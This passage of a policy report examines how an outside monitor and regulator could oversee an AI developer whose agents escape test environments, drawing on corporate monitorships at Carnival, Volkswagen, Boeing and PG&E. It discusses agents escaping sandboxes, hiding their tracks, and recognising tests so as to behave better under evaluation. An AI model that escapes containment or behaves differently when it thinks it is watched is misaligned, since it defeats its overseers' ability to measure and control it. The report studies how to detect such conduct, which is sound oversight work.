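METR has none of these powers at Anthropic, so it can't order a change or penalize the company. Krell, the critic of METR's small team, also told Global Security Mag that banks benefit from rotating examiners and decades of established process. But METR can tell the public what it thinks. Bank examiners have less freedom to do so because the law keeps their reports and ratings confidential, and even the bank may not publish them.

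There is fairly good evidence that bank supervision reduces risk. Kandrac and Schlusche studied a natural experiment among American savings and loan associations, lenders that specialized in mortgages. In 1983 their regulator moved one of its regional offices from Little Rock to Dallas. Most of the supervisory staff stayed behind, so for a while the lenders in that region faced much less scrutiny. They grew faster and took more risks than similar lenders elsewhere, and their failures later cost more. The region included Texas, which was also going through a boom and bust in oil and property, so the researchers had to separate the effects of the local economy from those of reduced supervision.

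Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser reached a similar conclusion by using differences in supervision between Federal Reserve districts. Supervisors spend more time on the largest banks in their district, so a bank can receive more attention than an equally large bank elsewhere because its neighbors are small. The banks that received more attention had less risky loans and less volatile results, but they were no less profitable and grew no more slowly. This suggests that close supervision need not slow a company down, although Gallo and colleagues' findings on patents suggest that monitors can.

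Neither study tests what observers achieve when they have no power to act. The failure of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023 suggests that observation alone isn't enough. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it collapsed, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve concluded in its own review that its supervisors had been slow to appreciate some of the problems and had not done enough to make the bank fix those they found. The bank-examiner comparison fits a monitor backed by Developer A's regulator better than it fits METR, because the monitor can report a problem to somebody with the power to stop a test.

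### Candor and publicity

HSBC, a British bank, signed a deferred prosecution agreement in 2012 after failing to stop drug traffickers from laundering money through it. The agreement required a monitor for five years, and in 2015 the monitor wrote a report of about 1,000 pages. A customer in a dispute with HSBC over his mortgage asked the judge in the criminal case for a copy. The judge agreed to release a redacted version, but the bank and the Justice Department appealed, and in 2017 the appeals court kept the report sealed.

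HSBC and the government had argued that employees would speak less openly to a monitor who might publish, and that criminals could exploit the weaknesses described in the report. The court decided the case on a different ground. It held that the judge had no role in supervising the agreement without evidence of misconduct by the prosecutors, so the report wasn't a judicial document that the public had a right to see. A report that a monitor files with a court to help it enforce a consent decree would have a better chance of becoming public, so an authority's choice of legal instrument can affect what outsiders learn years later.

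Martinez, the law professor who doubts that monitors' effects last, argued in the *Harvard Law Review* for public reporting of how monitorships turn out. Without it, customers and investors can't tell whether a company has changed, and other authorities can't tell which monitors do good work. Secrecy also limits research. Gallo and colleagues had to judge monitors by counting later penalties, probably in part because the monitors' reports are rarely public.

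Outside evaluators of AI have gradually gained more freedom to publish. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR explains that it did its early work on GPT-4 and Claude under nondisclosure agreements, with no right to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. As recently as June 2026, according to METR (2026), OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published about GPT-5.6 Sol. After the exercise at OpenAI that summer, METR and Redwood gave the company a 61-page report but gave the public only a broad summary, and they couldn't disclose where OpenAI had made redactions.

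Fear of harsh reviews isn't a strong reason for secrecy. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR concluded that part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic later expanded METR's access to employee level, though one company's response doesn't show how others would behave.

Security is a more serious concern. If the monitor described an open route out of Developer A's test environment, other people could use it before the engineers closed it. That justifies delaying publication, but not forbidding it permanently. A ban like Transluce's on publishing results about internal-only models would be especially damaging here, because Developer A's agents escape during testing, often before a model's release.

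Developer A's monitor could instead write a full report for the regulator and a shorter one for the public, released within 30 days. The public report would give a verdict on each duty, the number of escapes, and a list of anything Developer A had refused to provide. Technical details would follow once the engineers had closed the route, or after 90 days unless the regulator extended the delay. Developer A could propose redactions, but the regulator would decide. Neither report would name the employees who had spoken to the monitor, which would preserve most of the candor that HSBC worried about losing.

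### A million transcripts

Better access gives the monitor more to read, and agents write far more than people do. Suppose Developer A's agents produce a million transcripts a year, from tests and everyday work inside the company, and each takes a person five minutes to read. Reading them all would take about 83,000 hours. Six evaluators working 1,600 hours each would have 9,600 hours a year, enough to read less than 12 percent of the transcripts even if they did nothing else.

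How much this matters depends on what the evaluators are looking for. If agents try to get around a restriction in 1 percent of transcripts, a random sample of 1,000 would contain about ten such attempts. One evaluator could read that sample in about two weeks and conclude that the true rate was probably between 0.5 and 1.8 percent, which is precise enough to tell whether the problem is common.

Random sampling works badly for rare events. If each of Developer A's six escapes appears in just one transcript, a team reading random transcripts all year would have only about an even chance of finding at least one. Krell told Global Security Mag that two auditors in a large organization typically find real problems in the areas they have time to reach, and that the rest is sampling error presented as assurance.

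The team should therefore concentrate on the most dangerous work. If each of Developer A's 60,000 tests produced one transcript, the evaluators could read all of them in 5,000 hours, a little over half their time. They could then read a random sample of Developer A's other transcripts, in case agents were misbehaving where nobody expected it. Developer A must not know in advance which transcripts the sample will include.

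AI can read the rest, but not very reliably yet. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident had only six days on site, and said they had to delegate much of their analysis to AI agents with "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". According to Mother Jones, one of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

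Even an imperfect AI reviewer could greatly reduce the number of transcripts people have to read. Suppose 1,000 of the million transcripts contain an attempted escape, and the reviewer flags 90 percent of these along with 2 percent of the harmless ones. It would flag 20,880 transcripts, of which 900 would contain real attempts. People could check them all in 1,740 hours, less than a fifth of the team's time.

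The reviewer would still miss 100 attempts, and the evaluators would have trouble noticing because the misses would be scattered among about 979,000 unflagged transcripts. A random check of 10,000 would take 833 hours and find only about one. If the reviewer is Developer A's own model, it may also overlook the same tricks that Developer A's agents use. The monitor would do better to use another developer's model, hide transcripts of known escapes among the real ones, and count how many it catches. If it misses too many, the regulator could require Developer A to run fewer dangerous tests until people can review them.

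## Telling changed conduct from paperwork

A monitor with full access to a company still has to decide which evidence would show that the company has changed. Companies keep good records of what they do to comply, such as how many courses they run and how much they spend, but much poorer records of what their employees do wrong. The compliance researchers Benjamin van Rooij and Melissa Rorie make this point in *How Can We Tell Whether Compliance Programs Work?*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. They add that inspectors may see a business only after its managers have "spruced up" the premises, and that companies reporting their own violations are likely to leave out the most serious ones.

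### Signs of paper compliance

Each sign in the table has an innocent explanation, so a monitor needs a test that can tell the two apart.

| Sign | What the company can show | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Employees complete training but don't retain it | A completion rate near 100 percent | Ask unfamiliar questions before the course and again some months later |
| The safety officer can't stop work | A title and a place on the organization chart | Find the last time the officer objected to something profitable, and see what happened next |
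| Managers clean up sites before audits | Good audit results | Compare announced visits with unannounced ones |
| The company closes recommendations without a retest | A list of closed items | Have an outsider repeat the check that exposed the problem |
| Nobody calls the hotline | Few complaints | Ask employees in confidence what they have seen and whether they would report it |
| Discipline spares valuable employees | A list of people the company has punished | Compare it with everyone involved in a violation |

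Training is especially easy to measure badly. Soltes (2018), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Corporate Compliance Programs*, cites a survey in which half of the companies judged their training by the share of employees who finished it. He compares this to rating a teacher by how many exam papers the students hand in. He would test employees before the course and again weeks or months afterwards, drawing both sets of questions at random from the same bank so that the second test isn't easier. Suppose all of Developer A's engineers finish a containment course, and they score 60 percent before it, 85 percent the next day and 62 percent three months later. The completion rate would be 100 percent even though the engineers had retained almost none of what they learned.

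Employees can also know a rule and still break it, so Soltes would check whether those who have taken the course commit fewer violations than similar employees who haven't. He admits that this comparison works less well at a company that fails to detect many violations.

His test for discipline is simpler. A company that punished nine people last year looks strict if it had nine violations, but much less strict if it had 50 and punished only junior employees who brought in little revenue.

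Soltes proposes a statistical model to test whether hotline calls rise when alleged misconduct rises, after allowing for changes such as a larger workforce or a hotline that is easier to reach. This is better than comparing call totals with other companies' averages, since a low total may mean either few violations or employees who are afraid to report them. But the model needs a lot of data and a fairly good measure of misconduct that doesn't come from the hotline, which many companies won't have. Developer A has enough engineers to test its training this way, but six escapes a year are far too few for a regression.

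An officer's power is harder to measure than training. *Can Corporate Monitorships Improve Corporate Compliance?*, by Ford and Hess, cites a survey of 127 ethics and compliance officers in which a third had come under pressure from corporate officers not to investigate alleged misconduct, and half had felt such pressure from other managers. An officer who has never objected to anything may be powerless or timid, or may work for a company that behaves well. The monitor can learn more by asking what the officer knew about recent decisions and when.

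### What monitors examine in practice

Ford and Hess conducted 20 telephone interviews in the summer of 2008. Almost half were with people who had served as corporate monitors, and the rest were with regulators, compliance consultants and monitors of other kinds of organizations. All the monitors seemed to read the company's policies and interview people, but some saw no need to talk to anyone below upper management. Others made surprise visits to branch offices so that managers couldn't prepare employees first, or sat in on meetings to watch the company make decisions. These choices seemed to Ford and Hess to depend more on the monitor's background than on the settlement.

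Monitors who speak only to executives may get too favorable a picture. Research that Ford and Hess cite suggests that senior managers see their company as more ethical than lower-level employees do, partly because employees are afraid to pass bad news upward.

Monitors also disagreed about corporate culture. One thought his duties took him deep into it, while another, with a comparable assignment, found it hard to say what the word meant and kept to processes he could check. Even monitors who try to judge culture can misread it. A lawyer who later became a monitor had said that a rarely used hotline was evidence of a good culture. The consultants disagreed and recommended surveys and focus groups instead. (Surveys have problems of their own. Soltes warns that employees who have seen violations may be the ones who don't reply.)

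Ford and Hess conclude that a monitor who looks only for the right policies can't rule out a program that exists only on paper. They interviewed a small number of people who chose to take part, none of whom were officials at a monitored company. The interviews can show that some monitors worked this way, but not how many. Monitors may also have improved since 2008, although most of the people they interviewed had little chance to learn from each other.

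### Carnival's prepared ships

In 2016 Princess Cruise Lines, a subsidiary of Carnival, agreed to plead guilty to charges over dumping oily waste from one of its ships. The U.S. Department of Justice said the $40 million penalty was the largest ever for deliberate pollution by a ship. In April 2017 a federal judge, Patricia Seitz, put Princess on probation for five years. Ships from eight Carnival cruise lines had to follow an environmental compliance plan. An outside auditor inspected the ships, and a court-appointed monitor oversaw the company's progress.

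Within about two months, Carnival was sending teams to ships shortly before the auditor arrived. These "SWAT" teams, as the U.S. *Government's Final Status Report* (2022) calls them, found and fixed environmental problems without telling the auditor or the monitor. Seitz learned of the visits in December 2017, ordered Carnival to stop and added more inspections. Within days Carnival started a second secret program, which ran until March 2018. Carnival did not schedule these visits immediately before audits, according to Travel Weekly's *Details emerge in Carnival Corp.'s environmental-compliance case*.

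Carnival admitted to both programs in June 2019. Court filings showed that one purpose was to avoid bad audit findings, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Princess Cruise Lines and its Parent Company Plead Guilty*.

Compliance plans usually require a company to find and repair its own faults. Carnival's visits were harmful because they were secret. An auditor who can't visit every ship judges the fleet from a sample. If 40 of a company's 100 ships have a fault and the auditor visits 30 ships, the auditor should find about 12 with the fault. If the company repairs those 12 just before the visits, the auditor finds none and may conclude that the whole fleet is free of the fault, when 28 ships still have it. If the company had disclosed the 12 repairs, the auditor would have known to look for the same fault on other ships.

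Several of Carnival's other violations match the signs in the table:

- Employees on two ships deliberately falsified environmental training records.
- The manager responsible for compliance across the company lacked the authority the plan required, and didn't even know about the second program of secret visits.
- Carnival tried to redefine a "major non-conformity" so that a problem wouldn't count if the company had found and fixed it before the auditor did. After the government rejected the idea, a senior official at Carnival lobbied former colleagues at the Coast Guard.

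Carnival also told the court's overseers that security rules made unannounced audits impossible. Ships need to control who boards, but a company can clear inspectors in advance without knowing which day they will come.

In five years the auditor inspected ships 151 times and offices and other facilities on shore 31 times. It recorded 1,011 findings, and the company had closed or otherwise resolved all but 20 by the end. But a count of closed findings gives a minor repair on one ship the same weight as a fault in how the company investigates itself. In January 2022 Princess pleaded guilty to violating probation again, because it had failed to set up an independent office to investigate incidents. Outsiders had reported weaknesses in its investigations since the first year of probation, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Princess Cruise Lines Pleads Guilty to Second Revocation of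 Probation*. Managers had delayed and influenced draft reports. In at least one case, the U.S. government reports, the company invited an executive to comment on a draft about hotline allegations against that executive.

Much of this account comes from the prosecutors, who had reasons to stress how badly Carnival needed supervision. Carnival's guilty pleas support the main facts, but what those facts showed about its culture remained in dispute. The chairman and the chief executive signed a joint statement quoting the monitor's view that the company avoided uncomfortable information, then told the judge they didn't share that opinion. The prosecutors acknowledged that Carnival and its employees had made progress in many areas.

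### Random inspections in California

A company can't prepare only the sites that will be inspected if it doesn't know which ones an inspector will choose. From 1996 to 2006 California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, randomly selected some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones the agency hadn't selected.

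| Outcome after a random inspection | Difference from the comparison group | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Number of injuries | 9.4% lower | 2% to 16% lower |
| Cost of injuries | 26% lower | 8% to 40% lower |

The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced employment, sales or credit ratings. About 4.4 percent of the inspected companies had closed by 2006, compared with 5.6 percent of the others, a difference that chance could easily explain. They also found evidence that injuries stayed lower for at least five years, whereas the average benefit of corporate monitors seems to fade once the monitors leave.

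The researchers didn't have the list Cal/OSHA had drawn the names from, so they built a comparison group by matching companies on industry, region and size. For that reason, the U.S. Department of Labor rates the study's evidence of cause and effect as "moderate". Inspectors also had some discretion over which of the selected workplaces they visited. But the two groups had similar injury records and trends before the inspections, so the inspections likely caused at least part of the drop.

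The study compares an inspection with no inspection, so it can't show whether surprise visits work better than announced ones. It also covers small companies, with 34 employees on average, and hazards that inspectors already knew how to recognize. That makes it fairly good evidence for random checks in general, but weaker evidence for checks on an AI developer, where neither the company nor the inspector may know what a safe test environment looks like.

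The choice of data mattered as much as the random selection. Employers must keep a log of injuries, but inspectors often find the logs incomplete and tell employers to improve them. An inspection can therefore increase the number of recorded injuries even when fewer people are hurt. Levine (2012) told Congress that the injury rates reported by very large factories more than doubled in the late 1980s, after the federal safety agency fined a few of them millions of dollars for poor records. He and his colleagues avoided this problem by counting workers' compensation claims, because an inspection gives nobody a new reason to file one.

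### Volkswagen's certificate

Volkswagen installed software in its diesel cars that detected laboratory emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on during them. On the road, the same cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University helped expose the difference by fitting cars with portable instruments and driving them on ordinary roads.

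In January 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies, including obstruction of justice, pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and accept an independent monitor for three years. Larry Thompson, a former deputy attorney general, became the monitor that spring. He and his staff had to assess the company's compliance program and recommend improvements. Martinez writes on the CLS Blue Sky Blog that their work went beyond technical compliance to cover governance, internal reporting, openness and the accountability of leaders. She considers it a leading example of a monitorship meant to change a company's culture.

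The monitorship ended in September 2020, when Thompson certified that Volkswagen's compliance program was reasonably designed and implemented to prevent and detect fraud and environmental violations. How much this proves depends on where the evidence came from:

- The finding that the cars cheated rests on outside measurements, which Volkswagen could not control.
- The certificate rests on the judgment of an outsider, but a monitor works largely from the company's documents and interviews with its employees. It covers the program's design and operation, so it doesn't establish that employees now behave differently.
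- Volkswagen's own statements that its culture has improved come from the party with the most to gain from them.

Martinez reports no measurement of Volkswagen's culture before or after Thompson's work. Thompson may have changed it a great deal, but showing that would require something like repeated confidential surveys of employees, run by outsiders.

A car's emissions are easier to check than its maker's culture. Since 2017 the European Union has required road tests for new car models as well as laboratory tests. Road tests make this kind of cheating much harder, though they can't show whether engineers feel free to object to a dishonest design.

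### Checks that Developer A can't prepare for

Developer A's monitor could start by inspecting randomly chosen test environments without notice. Carnival's auditor has to board a ship, but this monitor can work from its own office with read-only access, provided the company's engineers can't see which environment it has opened. Software teams usually keep a history of every change to a system's settings, so the monitor can also compare an environment on the day of a check with the same environment a week earlier. If the settings keep getting stricter just before announced checks, somebody is preparing for them.

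The monitor should still announce some checks so that it can compare the results with those of unannounced ones. If it finds weaknesses in 2 of 50 environments when engineers expect the check and in 10 of 50 when they don't, the company knows how to secure its environments but isn't doing so routinely. If it finds weaknesses in 10 of 50 both times, the engineers probably don't know about them or can't fix them, and stricter supervision won't help much.

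The monitor can plant faults to test whether people and alarms react. For example, it might open a route out of a test environment that leads only to a decoy network. It would then record whether the engineers notice the route before the test, whether an alarm sounds if an agent uses it, and how long the named officer takes to stop the test. Only a few people at Developer A should know about the exercise, and one of them should be able to end it if something goes wrong.

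Soltes describes a similar test of conduct at two investment banks, which gave new analysts an exam, forbade them to look up answers online and told them nobody would lose their job for failing. More than 20 looked up answers anyway, on company computers, and the banks fired them. A written test about honesty would probably not have identified these analysts.

When Developer A says it has closed an escape route, an outside team should try the same route again, then variations of it. It should repeat the tests after the company installs a new model or changes the shared systems around the environment, since either could reopen the route. Haugh and Chen, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, recommend the same sequence for monitorships generally, in which the monitor measures conduct, introduces a change and measures again. The monitor has to take the first measurement before the reforms begin to be able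 to tell whether they made a difference.

### More recorded incidents, fewer real ones

Escapes should also be measured against how much the agents were doing. Suppose Developer A's 60,000 tests last year averaged five agent-hours each, where an agent-hour is one agent working for one hour. The six escapes then amount to 2 per 100,000 agent-hours. If the company runs three times as many agent-hours next year and has nine escapes, the rate falls to 1 per 100,000 even though the count rises by half.

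The regulator needs both figures. The rate shows whether each hour of testing has become safer, while the count is a closer measure of the danger the public faces. The monitor should calculate the rate separately for hacking tests and other dangerous work, so that Developer A can't lower it by adding harmless tasks.

Better detection makes both figures harder to interpret, as it did with the factories' injury logs. Suppose Developer A's agents escaped 12 times last year and the company noticed six of those escapes. The company then improves both its test environments and its monitoring. Actual escapes fall to nine, and the company notices 90 percent of them, or about eight.

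| | Real escapes | Share noticed | Recorded escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last year | 12 | 50% | 6 |
| This year | 9 | 90% | About 8 |

Real escapes have fallen by a quarter, but recorded escapes have risen by about a third, so a regulator that looked only at the record would punish the company even though it had improved.

The monitor can correct for this by staging escapes. If it stages 20 and the company notices 10, the company probably notices about half of the real ones too, so six recorded real escapes suggest a total of about 12. This estimate is rough because, with 20 trials, the true share noticed could be anywhere from about 30 to 70 percent, and real agents may hide their tracks better than the monitor does.

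The equivalent of Levine's compensation claims would be a record produced by someone other than Developer A. An internet provider's traffic logs might show connections that Developer A missed, and other companies could report intrusions directly to the regulator. Such reports can reveal what a developer's own monitoring misses, as Hugging Face's warning to OpenAI apparently did. But they will mostly cover escapes that reach somebody else's systems, and only if the victim notices.

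### Models that recognize a test

A model may recognize a test even when the company's engineers weren't told about it. Apollo Research and other evaluators have found that models sometimes write, in the reasoning they produce before acting, that they are probably being tested. A model that recognizes a test may behave better in it than in ordinary work. Nobody has to program this deliberately, as Volkswagen's engineers did, because a model can notice clues such as an invented company name or a problem that seems too neat.

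A monitor can make its tests harder to recognize by building them from real tasks, with the same tools, files and interruptions that agents normally encounter. It can also compare agents' behavior in tests with their behavior in a random sample of everyday work. If agents try to get around a restriction in 0.1 percent of tests but 1 percent of ordinary tasks of similar difficulty, the tests underestimate how often they do so in practice. The comparison only works if both sets of tasks give agents similar reasons and opportunities to get around the restriction.

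A model's written reasoning can help show whether it has noticed a test, but a model doesn't always write down what influences it. Never mentioning a test is only weak evidence that it hasn't noticed one. Similarly, an agent that suspects a planted escape route is a decoy may leave it alone. The monitor should therefore use planted faults to draw conclusions about the company's engineers and alarms, and be more cautious about using them to judge the model.

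### How much luck can explain

Developer A averages six escapes a year, so going the first six months under the order without one would be encouraging. If nothing had changed, the expected number in that time would be three, and the chance of having none would be about 5 percent. This assumes that escapes happen independently at a steady rate, which makes the chance of none e⁻³.

Suppose the regulator thought beforehand that the order had a one-in-four chance of halving the rate and would otherwise do nothing. Six clean months would happen 22 percent of the time at half the old rate and 5 percent of the time at the old rate. After seeing them, the regulator should raise its estimate that the order worked from 25 percent to about 60 percent, not to 95 percent.

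The company might also choose which six months to talk about. Over three years at the old rate, there is about a 61 percent chance of at least one six-month stretch without an escape, so Developer A could probably point to such a stretch even if it had changed nothing. The order should specify in advance the period on which the company will be judged.

A moderate improvement is much harder to detect. A 25 percent fall over three years, from 18 expected escapes to 13.5, is about one standard deviation (4.2 escapes), which is too small to distinguish from chance.

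A regulator that wants no more than a 5 percent chance of crediting a company that hasn't changed would have to require ten or fewer escapes in three years. A company that had cut its rate by a quarter would meet that target only about one time in five, so the regulator would usually miss an improvement of that size. A company that had halved its rate would meet it about seven times in ten.

Even these figures are optimistic, because they are calculated as if the old rate were known. Six escapes in one year could come from a true average anywhere between about two and 13. Escapes may also come in clusters, since one weakness can let out many agents within days, and clustering makes quiet periods more common than calculated.

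The regulator can learn faster from events that happen more often than escapes. Suppose agents try to get around a restriction in 1 percent of Developer A's transcripts, and the monitor reads a random 20,000 of them each year. The monitor would expect to find about 200 attempts in the first sample and, if the rate fell by a quarter, 150 in the second. That difference is about 2.7 standard deviations, which would rarely happen by chance. Reading each sample would take about 1,700 hours, or roughly one evaluator's working year. The regulator can also use planted faults to check for improvement within a year. If engineers find 12 of 20 in the first round and 18 of 20 a year later, the improvement is probably real, as long as the second set was just as hard to find.

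## Enforcing the order and ending it

Even good evidence that a company hasn't changed is of little use unless the regulator can act on it. The first version of Developer A's order sets a fixed penalty for each missed duty and lapses after three years unless the regulator shows a breach. Neither term deals with a company that pays the penalties and carries on as before.

### Responses to a breach

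The table lists the usual responses to a breach, from the mildest to the most severe.

| Response | What it does | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | Gives the company a set time to correct the fault | The company loses nothing by using all of it |
| Fixed penalty | Charges a sum for each missed duty or each day of delay | Managers may treat it as a cost of doing business |
| Extended term | Keeps the company under the order for longer | It prolongs an arrangement that may not be working |
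| Wider monitor powers | Opens more sites, systems or subjects to inspection | More findings don't help if nobody acts on them |
| Removal of officers | Takes decisions away from the people responsible | Few authorities outside banking can do it, and successors may face the same incentives |
| Contempt of court | Lets a judge fine, or occasionally jail, those who defy a court order | It requires a court order with clear wording |
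| Revived prosecution | Brings back the charge that prosecutors had suspended | It is slow and can hurt people who did nothing wrong |

American prosecutors rarely use the most severe responses to a breach. *Follow-up Enforcement* (Jennings, 2021) cites a count by the advocacy group Public Citizen, which found 38 companies that faced another criminal case after signing a deferred or non-prosecution agreement. Only seven faced consequences for breaching the earlier agreement. Those consequences were longer supervision, a payment or both.

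Jennings gives several reasons. Agencies would rather work on new cases than police old settlements, and they usually need internal approval to declare a breach. A company can also contest the breach in court. Most agreements give prosecutors few options between doing nothing and reviving the whole case, so prosecutors tend to save revival for extreme violations. The parties can reduce this problem by writing intermediate steps into the order before any breach.

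### Threats the company may not believe

Severely punishing a company can also hurt its employees, shareholders and customers. Jennings points out that prosecutors often settle to avoid this harm, and they will have the same worry if the company breaks the settlement. The worry is greatest when the public depends on the company. Boeing, for example, is one of two dominant makers of large airliners and a major military supplier. A court can't close an electric utility without cutting off its customers' power. A frontier developer may be in a similar position if hospitals and government agencies depend on its models.

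Suppose a regulator threatens to shut down all of Developer A's work if it breaks the order, which would cost the company $1 billion. If managers think there is only a 1 percent chance that the regulator would do it, the expected cost of a breach is $10 million. If the regulator instead collected a $20 million penalty after nine breaches out of ten, the expected cost would be $18 million. The smaller penalty deters more, and it does less damage when the regulator imposes it.

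The regulator can also limit the threat to the dangerous activity and spare the services people depend on. For example, it could suspend Developer A's hacking tests without interrupting service to any customer.

### Boeing's broken agreement

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The Fifth Circuit's *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) recounts that the pilots were unfamiliar with changes Boeing had made to a flight-control system. In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States, alleging that two employees had deliberately misled the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about those changes. The same day, it filed a deferred prosecution agreement in which Boeing admitted responsibility and promised to improve its compliance program.

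The agreement with Boeing did not require a monitor. Prosecutors reasoned that the misconduct was not widespread, that senior managers had not taken part, and that the company had already begun to reform. Boeing was to report on its own progress for three years.

On January 5, 2024, two days before those three years ended, a panel covering an unused doorway blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. In the Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026), the families' lawyer Paul Cassell treats the blowout as exposing Boeing's failure to keep its safety promises. In May the Justice Department told the court that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to design, implement and enforce a program to prevent and detect fraud throughout its operations, according to the department's *United States v. The Boeing Company*.

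It is hard to know whether a monitor would have prevented the blowout. The 2021 case was about deceiving a regulator, and a monitor assigned to look for fraud might never have inspected the factory floor. But a monitor could probably have warned prosecutors well before the final week that the program was inadequate.

In July 2024 Boeing agreed to plead guilty, serve probation and accept an independent monitor. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the agreement that December. He objected that Boeing could veto the government's choice of monitor, that the court had too small a role, and that the parties had to consider diversity in choosing the monitor.

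After the change of administration, prosecutors stopped seeking a guilty plea. In a May 2025 non-prosecution agreement, Boeing promised to pay a $243.6 million fine, $444.5 million for the victims' families, and $455 million for its compliance, safety and quality programs, according to Newsmax's *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026). Boeing would choose an "Independent Compliance Consultant" instead of having a monitor. Prosecutors asked O'Connor to dismiss the charge.

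The government argued that the agreement secured money and reforms immediately, whereas a jury might acquit Boeing, as one had already acquitted a Boeing technical pilot. It also said Boeing had made meaningful progress on its compliance program.

The families were divided. WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026) reports that Boeing's lawyer told the appeals court that more than 60 families supported the agreement and dozens more did not oppose it. Those who objected argued that Boeing was buying its way out of a conviction, that nobody independent would check its reforms, and that the time limit for prosecution had run out, so the government could do nothing if Boeing broke its word again.

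O'Connor largely agreed with the objectors on the substance. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), he called the risk of acquittal "unserious" because Boeing had signed a confession to every element of the charge. He also noted that the government had insisted a year earlier that Boeing couldn't fix its culture without an independent monitor, but now trusted Boeing to do so with a consultant the company chose itself. He concluded that the agreement did not secure the accountability needed to keep passengers safe.

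He dismissed the charge anyway, on November 6, 2025. Under the precedents that bound him, a judge may refuse a prosecutor's request to drop a case only if the prosecutor is acting in bad faith, offers no real reasons or has neglected the victims' legal rights. A judge may not refuse just because he disagrees with the prosecutor about the public interest.

On March 31, 2026, the Fifth Circuit rejected the families' challenges. It held that the 2021 agreement no longer bound anyone once Boeing breached it, so there was nothing left to set aside. It also held that prosecutors had consulted the families properly about the new agreement, and that the court had no power under the law on victims' rights to review whether the dismissal was wise. Cassell calls this a bait and switch, because the same court told the families in 2023 that their challenge came too early. The court denied a rehearing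 in May.

The Fifth Circuit rejected the objectors' reading of the time limit. If Boeing breaks the new agreement, prosecutors can bring the old charge again, because the time limit had not expired when the two sides signed. Boeing's managers might still doubt the threat, since the last finding of breach led to 18 months of negotiation and litigation and ended with no conviction and no monitor. It did cost Boeing about $1.1 billion, far more than the $3.1 million the FAA proposed to fine it in September 2025 over safety violations and interference with safety officials' independence.

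Two changes to the 2021 agreement could have avoided much of this. It could have named a monitor in advance who would start work as soon as prosecutors found a breach, leaving Boeing nothing to negotiate. The reforms could also have been put in a court decree, which would have given O'Connor more say over whether to end them.

### PG&E's five years on probation

PG&E, which supplies gas and electricity to much of northern California, had both a monitor and a determined judge. One of its gas pipelines exploded in San Bruno in 2010 and killed eight people, and in 2016 a jury convicted the company of six felonies. In January 2017 a federal court put PG&E on probation for five years and imposed a monitor. The original probation conditions dealt mainly with gas, PG&E's compliance program and general safety.

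PG&E did well on gas. It had to pressure-test 500 miles of pipeline in two years and tested 540. The monitor's team attended some of the tests and checked the mileage. The monitor's final report, published with the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Request for Critiques* (2021), calls the improvement real and significant and notes that no pipeline explosion had killed or injured a customer since San Bruno. This is weak evidence that the monitor helped, because the record was equally clean in the years between San Bruno and probation.

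PG&E's electric lines turned out to be the bigger danger. Fires involving its equipment killed 22 people in 2017. The next year the Camp Fire destroyed the town of Paradise, and PG&E later pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter. In April 2019 Judge William Alsup added conditions requiring PG&E to obey the laws on clearing trees near its lines, meet the targets in its state-approved wildfire plan, keep accurate records, and provide enough money and staff for this work. The monitor began inspecting the lines without notice.

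That July the monitor reported 3,280 hazardous trees that PG&E's contractors seemed to have missed, according to Courthouse News. More than half of the stretches the team had inspected fell short of PG&E's own standard. PG&E then rewrote its instructions and retrained its workers. By 2021, 99.5 percent of the inspected trees in the enhanced clearance program met the standard. But the monitor estimated that workers had still missed about 60,000 trees in the most fire-prone areas, because PG&E has so many near its lines.

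PG&E also largely met the numerical targets in its wildfire plan, sometimes in ways that did little to prevent fires:

- In 2019 only 18.6 percent of its enhanced tree clearance was in the riskiest tenth of the area, and in 2020 the share fell to 6.3 percent. The monitor told Alsup that PG&E had counted stretches of line with few trees or none, Claims Journal (2020) reported.
- It reached its 2019 and 2020 targets for strengthening power lines only by counting lines it had rebuilt after wildfires, including fires that its own equipment had caused.
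- Its yearly target for enhanced clearance fell from 2,450 miles to 1,800, with the state's approval.

After the monitor complained about the choice of locations, a new chief risk officer took over setting priorities, and in 2021 more than 80 percent of the enhanced work was in the riskiest tenth. But that July a tree fell on a PG&E line and started the Dixie Fire, the second largest in California's history.

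In *Final Comments of District Court Upon Expiration of PG&E's Probation* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2022), Alsup wrote that PG&E had set at least 31 wildfires while on probation, burning nearly 1.5 million acres and killing 113 people. He wrote that the court had tried hard to rehabilitate the company but "must acknowledge failure".

He blamed two habits in particular. PG&E left tree work to contractors, which saved money and gave it somebody to blame in court. He had eventually made it hire and train at least 30 inspectors of its own, and he regretted not requiring more. PG&E also preferred to keep the power on during windstorms. After the 2017 fires he had proposed requiring it to shut off endangered lines before windstorms, but PG&E objected strongly, so he only urged it to do so. PG&E later adopted such a program, and its local distribution lines started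 no fires in the severe windstorms of 2019. When customers complained about the outages, PG&E relaxed its criteria for shutting off lines. In 2020 a tree fell on a line that was still live and started a fire that killed four people.

### Did the order fail, or did the hazard outrun it?

PG&E blamed global warming, drought and bark beetles for the fires. In its *Response to Request for a Final Report* (2021), it also told the court that its dialogue with the judge had led to many concrete safety improvements. Both claims have some support. The company had neglected its trees for decades, and Alsup estimated that it would need at least seven more years to catch up, so no five-year order could have cleared the backlog.

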